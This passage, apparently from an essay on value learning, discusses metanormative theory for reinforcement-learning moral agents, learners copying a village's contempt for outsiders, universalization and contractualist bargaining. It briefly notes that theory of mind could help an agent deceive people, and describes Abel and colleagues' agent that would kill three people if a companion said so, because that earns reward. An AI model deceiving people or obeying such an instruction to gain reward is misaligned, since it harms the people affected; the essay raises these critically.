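Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, set out when the behaviour of an agent trained by reinforcement learning counts as moral. They draw on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that asks what morality shares with other standards, such as law and self-interest. They argue that an agent needs one reward function for morality and another for its own goals. They criticise a version of Pac-Man in which the agent learns from demonstrations not to eat ghosts, because the learned reward mixes moral penalties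 with points for playing well, which makes it impossible to tell which actions are morally right and which are merely good play.

They also object to reducing morality to one number, because people usually have several reasons for and against an action. Another design gives each value its own reward but ranks the values in a fixed order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise can matter more than someone's welfare. The weights in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model are more flexible than a fixed ranking, since a large enough benefit to a stranger can outweigh a small one to a sister.

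### Can a learner find out that its society is wrong?

A learner can know what its neighbours value without knowing whether they are right. Suppose every adult in a village gives outsiders a weight of 0. The average is 0, so a child who learns by external alignment will let travellers starve, and the formula does not count this as a mistake. The child would also fail the test proposed in the first section, under which someone who holds fairness as a moral value keeps dividing things fairly after learning that nobody else does. She would become kinder if she moved to a kinder village and grew fond of the people there, but she might lose that kindness if she moved back.

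The objection applies beyond this model. According to IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption that following people's preferences means following their values. The two can differ in a single person, as with de Font-Reaulx's smoker, and in an unjust society even widely shared preferences can be wrong. A better theory of mind doesn't solve this problem, since it also helps an agent deceive people, and *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) calls theory of mind "dual-use".

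Agreement might still be some evidence of what is right. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found that people treat consensus about a moral claim as a sign that it is true for everyone. This is reasonable if those who agree judged the claim independently. But external alignment produces agreement by copying. If a thousand villagers learned contempt for outsiders from their parents, their agreement is hardly better evidence than one villager's opinion.

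Internal alignment is a partial answer, since a learner who loves an outsider can come to reject what everyone taught her. But it only makes principles consistent with feelings, so a learner who hates an outsider narrows her principles to match. Some people also act against their principles without changing them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite Huckleberry Finn, who befriends the runaway slave Jim, as someone who revises his values. But in the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's 1974 reading, Huck protects Jim out of sympathy, never doubts that helping a slave escape is wrong, and concludes that he himself is wicked.

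Universalization helped language models share a lake when researchers included it in the prompt. It doesn't depend on what an agent's neighbours approve of. In 2020 Sydney Levine and colleagues asked people about a fisherman who uses a new hook that would empty the lake if everyone used it. People judged him more harshly if many others wanted to use the hook, even though none of them used it. A learner could apply this test to a custom that its whole society accepts. But the learner has to decide whose losses count, because a slaveholder who considers only slaveholders' welfare will find that things go well if they all keep slaves.

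Contractualist theories address this by asking which rules everyone affected could accept. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that their six principles might come from such a bargain, made either when a society forms or in people's minds as they deal with one another. Ana, for example, can give up 1 so that the traveller gains 5. If neither knew which role they would have, each would expect (5 − 1)/2 = 2 from a rule of helping and 0 from a rule of refusing, so both would choose helping. Theory of mind is useful because the learner has to work out what each person stands to gain or lose. However, the result depends on neither person knowing their role. If Ana bargained as herself with a traveller who would never return, she would gain nothing by agreeing to help. The equal starting point protects the traveller, but it is a moral assumption that the learner cannot get from watching how people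 actually bargain.

Metanormative theory shows what is missing but does not supply it. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a 2016 example by David Abel and colleagues, in which an agent doesn't know whether it ought to bake a cake for three people or kill them. Its best policy is to ask a companion and then do as it is told, so it would kill the three people if the companion said that this was right. The policy, which its designers call sensible, is sensible only as a way to earn reward.

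Knoks and Slavkovik also separate two questions people might ask an agent. The first is why an action is right, which can be answered with a fact, such as that people are dying. The second is why that fact is a reason at all, which requires a moral theory to answer. An agent with labelled weights could answer the first. Asked why Dan should refuse the traveller, it could reply that she is an outsider and would gain too little. It could not defend giving outsiders so little weight, except by pointing out that the villagers do. But people can at least see what the agent relies on and object to it, which is much harder when its values are spread through a single learned reward.
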